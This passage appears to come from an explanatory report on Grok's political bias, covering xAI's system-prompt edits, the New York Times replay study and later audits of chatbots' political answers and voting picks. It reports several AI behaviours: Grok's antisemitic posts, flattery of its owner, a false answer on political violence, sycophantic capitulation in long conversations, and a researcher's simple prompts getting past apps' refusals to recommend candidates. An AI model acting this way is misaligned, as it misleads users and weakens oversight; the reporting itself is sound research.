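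xAI also restored the line permitting Grok to be politically incorrect. The Verge's *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler* reports that xAI removed the line only briefly, and MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reports that it was in the prompt after the 15 July fix. In the meantime, xAI had tightened the wording. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, one revised version required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims" and told Grok to presume that X users, as well as the media, were biased. These changes made the prompt more even-handed than the 6 July version.

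In mid-July Musk called political neutrality a serious challenge because of what is on the Internet. He had given the same explanation in 2023, but by July 2025 xAI had spent weeks trying to overcome the problem with instructions to Grok. Roon, a pseudonymous AI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought that approach would fail. He wrote that a prompt can push a chatbot to the right, but it turns the model into a "bundle of internal contradictions". In his view, doing it properly would take thousands of well-chosen examples of answers to touchy questions.

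### The New York Times study

In September 2025 the New York Times published "How Elon Musk is Remaking Grok in His Image", which tested how far the prompt changes had shifted Grok's answers to political questions. WBUR (2025) interviewed Kate Conger, one of the reporters, about the analysis, which covered thousands of answers. The reporters repeatedly sent Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research centre at the University of Chicago. They used Grok's API, each time adding a system prompt that xAI had used on an earlier date.

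By 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers had shifted to the right, especially on questions about government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that answers had grown more conservative since May, swung sharply left with the first update after the MechaHitler posts, and swung back within days. For example, when asked how many genders there are, Grok answered "potentially infinite" with the prompt of 8 July, but with that of 11 July it called this idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

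The Times compared Grok's answers under two prompts on political violence, the subject of Musk's June complaint. With the 16 May prompt, Grok avoided the factual question of whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, saying it lacked "neutral statistics". With the 6 July prompt, it answered that "the left has been associated with more violent incidents", which contradicted the evidence. The change satisfied Musk's complaint at the expense of truth-seeking, and it did not make Grok more neutral, because Grok now took a side.

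In the other well-known example, a user on X asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning". The next day Grok gave low fertility rates as the answer, a theme Musk often raises. The question is a matter of opinion, and neither answer is neutral. The case is telling because the new answer was Musk's own view and came on the schedule he had announced.

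The Times also put its questions to a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without the consumer instructions. According to The Decoder, this version gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that much of the public bot's slant came from xAI's instructions rather than its training text. However, eWeek notes that the Times also cited studies in which ChatGPT and Gemini lean left, so Musk could reply that the business version had the slant he was trying to correct.

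Replaying old prompts shows what the prompts do, but not the effect of other things that changed during the same weeks, such as fine-tuning and the posts Grok was reading on X. The published prompts also lacked the instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour on 8 July, so the test could not recreate the bot that called itself MechaHitler. Counting the answers that moved right does not show how far each one moved, or whether it moved away from neutrality, which depends on where it started. Because answers moved in opposite directions on different subjects, the changes could cancel out in an average.

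## What outside tests found, and Musk's later claims

On 4 November 2025, when several American states voted, conservatives on X found that Grok was telling people to vote for Democrats. PJ Media's *Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots* (2025) describes a screenshot in which a user showed Grok a Virginia ballot and Grok recommended every Democrat on it. The article's writer then tried part of a California ballot, and Grok recommended voting for Governor Gavin Newsom's redistricting proposition. Researchers at the conservative watchdog MRC Free Speech America (2025) asked about New York City, and Grok's "non-partisan recommendation" was the Democrat in each of six races, including Zohran Mamdani for mayor.

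These examples show that Grok would still tell people how to vote four months after the July updates, and that Musk's changes had not made it reliably favour Republicans. They cannot show how often Grok favoured one party, because they came from people who were looking for bias and all three places lean Democratic.

Later that month users found Grok praising Musk extravagantly, for example by judging him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", or questions designed to trick a model into a bad answer, much as he had explained the Hitler posts. His explanation would be more convincing if the same questions had drawn equal praise for other people, which would suggest that users could manipulate Grok into flattering anyone rather than that it was biased towards its owner. But *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore,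 2026) reports that a year later Grok was publicly rebuking Musk over the people he associated with on X.

### "Non-woke", "BASED" and "balanced"

By early 2026 Musk and xAI were describing Grok's politics differently. *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026) quotes an xAI spokesperson calling the new Grok 4.20 "the only non-woke AI in existence". Musk wrote that it was "BASED" and the only AI that "doesn't equivocate" when asked whether America is on stolen land. His screenshots showed Grok answering "No", ChatGPT and Claude answering yes, and Gemini calling the matter complex. In another post he shared, Grok gave a flat "No" when asked whether Trump is racist, while the other three chatbots declined to answer yes or no. Other users posted that Grok had answered "yes" when asked whether Trump was right to authorise the strike on Iran.

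Calling Grok "non-woke" and "based" does not promise neutrality, because a chatbot could fit both descriptions by always taking the conservative side. In 2023 Musk dismissed the Political Compass Test partly because its questions lacked nuance, but in 2026 he presented one-word answers to disputed questions as a strength and his rivals' nuance as a weakness. The spokesperson defended such answers as "maximum truth", but facts alone cannot settle whether the strike on Iran was right.

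In June 2026 Musk wrote "Grok is balanced", which is closer to his original wording. But he was describing Grok as already balanced and made no further commitment for xAI. Neither he nor the company appears to have renewed the 2023 pledge since.

### How Americans and reporters rated Grok's answers

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes the first round of tests by Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford University, published in May 2025. The researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, and more than 10,000 Americans rated the answers for political slant. The questions covered subjects such as the death penalty and school vouchers, on which people can agree about the facts and still disagree. Both Republican and Democratic raters saw xAI's models as the second most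 left-leaning, after OpenAI's. Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

The researchers repeated the exercise with models available by late summer 2025, after the MechaHitler posts, and this time Grok came out as the most left-slanted. Hall, writing in Free Systems, found this surprising given Musk's views. The result also seems to conflict with the New York Times study, in which the July prompt changes moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right. The likely reason is that the Times used xAI's own prompts, while Westwood, Hall and Grimmer gave every model the same short instructions about length and style, so they were probably testing Grok without the prompts that shape its answers on X.

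Their method measures how people perceive answers, and Hall accepts that an answer people consider neutral may be factually wrong. When OpenAI objected that it aims for neutrality, the three replied that, whatever the companies' motives, "the models look left-slanted to users by default" (Fox Business, *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*).

Some results from 2025 were more favourable to Grok. In January, Grok Beta came second least biased of 20 chatbots in Rozado's Manhattan Institute ranking. All 20 leaned left, so a high rank meant a milder lean. The ranking did not use human raters, and Rozado warns that a different mix of measures might produce a different order. Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* scored answers from four models on a seven-point scale and found Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 the closest to neutral, though both were still left of centre. But Grok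 was also the most likely to take extreme positions, so its average may look moderate partly because strong answers in opposite directions cancel out. Its answers about Musk's companies were harsher than those of the other three models.

The Washington Post reused the Dartmouth and Stanford questions in June 2026 but limited answers to 30 words. A reporter sorted each answer by whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both, according to *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). The Post asked every question five times and found the results fairly stable. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave wholly left-leaning answers even more often. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* lists Grok's answers as 40% left only, 33% right only and 27% both.

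The gap between left and right comes to two answers out of 30, which is too few to support a firm claim that Grok 4.3 leaned left. The share of answers that gave both sides is more informative. It was 27% for Grok and 93% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok therefore did badly by the standard of presenting each side's case, though it did well by the middle-position standard because its one-sided answers nearly balanced.

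On trans rights, Grok gave only the right-leaning position, which Musk shares. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* takes this as a sign that someone deliberately intervened on certain topics. That is possible, but a match on one topic is weak evidence, and a model could pick up the same view from its training text.

The word limit probably produced many of the one-sided answers. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports a rerun of the Post's test with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The Post had found that 80% of GPT's answers gave only left-leaning arguments. This fell to 62% without the word limit, and to 34% without any of the Post's instructions. One of those instructions told the model not to give "the essay" a title, and the rerun suggests that the word "essay" made models more likely to argue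 only one side.

The essay also objects to the questions. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, and the scoring treated "yes" as the right-leaning answer, although most Republicans would reject it. With such fringe questions also removed, GPT's left-only share was 15.8% and Claude's was zero. The rerun did not include Grok, but the same changes could easily erase or reverse a margin of two answers.

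OpenAI said it could not replicate the Post's findings, Google said it could not reproduce its one-sided answers, and Anthropic said the test did not reflect how most people use its products. xAI did not respond.

### Forced votes in the midterms

Two tests from 2026 found that Grok leaned right. In one, in May, the evaluation company Forum AI asked Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. Grok had the highest error rate and a rightward tilt. The errors matter too, because Musk also wants Grok to be truth-seeking. Forum AI's headline figure, that 90% of election answers failed, is less useful here because it combines accuracy, bias and choice of sources.

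In October, Convovo, a research and design studio led by Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh, reported how Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered when asked whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. Convovo used the API with web search on, asked the question three times per race, and told the models to name one candidate without hedging. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), Grok picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT picked the Democrat in 97%.

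Those percentages leave out refusals. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report based on Convovo's published data, counts 952 Republicans among Grok's 1,038 choices of a major-party candidate. But Grok gave 1,437 answers in all, including 375 refusals, so it recommended a Republican in about two-thirds of all its answers. It chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts, so it was not simply backing likely winners. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts. Parikh found one exception to Grok's pattern. Grok suggested the Democrat more often when the Republican faced a scandal such as claims of sexual harassment.

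A forced choice can turn a slight preference into a lopsided score. In *The One-Word Census*, an earlier experiment, Parikh (2026) asked 44 models to pick any word, and they picked "serendipity" 41% of the time, though it is not much better than thousands of other words. Similarly, a model that finds one party's candidates only slightly more persuasive might choose them nearly every time, so the 92% measures how consistent Grok's preference was, not how strong.

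Most voters would not have seen these recommendations, because both companies' consumer apps refused to answer Convovo's question. OpenAI's main defence was that the API does not reflect the experience of using ChatGPT. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), an audit done just before the election, supports this. It had 160 Americans put questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, and only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. However, answers moved slightly toward the user's own party when ChatGPT's memory was on, so an app can avoid endorsements and still have a slant.

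The audit did not cover Grok. Grok had recommended candidates freely in November 2025 but refused to in October 2026, though the change may be superficial. Parikh later got around the refusals in both apps with simple prompts, and the resulting recommendations largely matched those from the API. xAI did not respond before publication to TechCrunch, which first reported the study.

### What Grok searched for, and the text nobody could see

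At TechCrunch's request, Parikh repeated 30 of the races with web search off and the candidates' names supplied. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24. Grok refused in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. The results were similar in a larger run of all 479 races, where Grok refused all three times in 441 races and GPT in 43. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in the model itself, while for Grok "it really is the search pattern". As 林 points out, Convovo had changed the information about the candidates as well as the access to search, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of search.

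The sources Grok found could well have pushed it to the right. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in its search results for 39% of answers, the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%, and X in 41%. Each of these three appeared for fewer than half of the answers, so none of them alone explains the result. Grok also found nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit.

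The model may still be partly responsible for the lean it shows with search on, since Grok writes its own queries. It looked up immigration, taxes, crime and energy, while GPT was more likely to look up healthcare and abortion. Parikh suspects that both models were searching for support for a lean they already had. If so, switching off search may have made Grok choose a candidate less often without removing its preference. But Grok was more likely than GPT to search for both candidates, and the three Democrats it chose without search don't suggest a hidden preference for Republicans.

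Search can also pull Grok to the left. In a study of Japan's general election of February 2026, Miyazaki and Hall gave invented voter profiles to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Grok 4.1 Fast, and collected 36,300 responses. All five overwhelmingly directed voters with left-wing views to the Japanese Communist Party, although the ballot had eleven parties. According to Stanford FSI, the researchers attribute this to the information the models could reach, which they think may shape voting advice as much as training does.

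Convovo also found that every request to Grok's API carried about 1,240 extra tokens (words or parts of words) that the researchers had not written and could neither read nor remove. Parikh called them potentially "hidden instructions", which could have influenced Grok's answers, but they may be harmless, such as directions for using the search tool. An instruction to favour Republicans would be hard to reconcile with Grok's behaviour when search was off, unless xAI included it only in requests that allowed searching.

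The secrecy is a problem even if the text is harmless. If the extra tokens are instructions, they are the kind of text that xAI promised in May 2025 to publish, and developers cannot compare them with xAI's published prompts without seeing them. It is easy to be suspicious because Musk gave more than $445 million to support Republicans in these midterms, though Bot Mutiny notes that the report offered no evidence that donations had shaped either model's answers.

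### Opposite rankings for the same models

The most favourable recent result for Grok comes from the research group Vetto, which tested how well chatbots stay neutral in long arguments. In conversations of 26 to 30 messages, a second AI model played users with set political views and pressed the chatbot to agree. Four other models judged each conversation on up to 11 criteria, such as whether the chatbot had stated a partisan opinion or changed its position under pressure. Grok 4.3 came first with a pass rate of 72%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 57%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 30%.

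The Post had tested the same versions of Grok and Gemini and found Gemini far more balanced. Both findings can be right, because the Post scored single answers and Vetto scored whole conversations. In one of Vetto's examples, a simulated nurse with strong Democratic views asked Gemini to confirm that the economy had been better under Biden than under Trump. Gemini first said there was no universally accepted answer, but ten turns later it told the nurse "You are absolutely right". Grok kept its position in 61% of conversations and Gemini in 4%. One of the four judges was an older Grok model, but all four ranked the chatbots in the same order.

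Vetto also found signs of a conservative tilt. Grok passed 80% of the criteria when the simulated user was on the economic left and 66% when the user was on the right, perhaps because a model resists pressure less when it already leans the user's way. Vetto treats the gap as only suggestive, since some topics may be harder than others. When a user demanded a single name for Brazil's 2026 presidential election, Grok answered "Flávio Bolsonaro", the right-wing candidate.

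Differences between versions could explain some of the remaining disagreement. The Post tested Grok 4.3 in June and Convovo tested Grok 4.7 in October, and xAI may have changed the model's politics in between. But the Post asked about policies and Convovo about candidates, and neither put its questions to both versions. Without search, Grok 4.7 mostly refused, and nothing it did suggests that the model itself had moved to the right.
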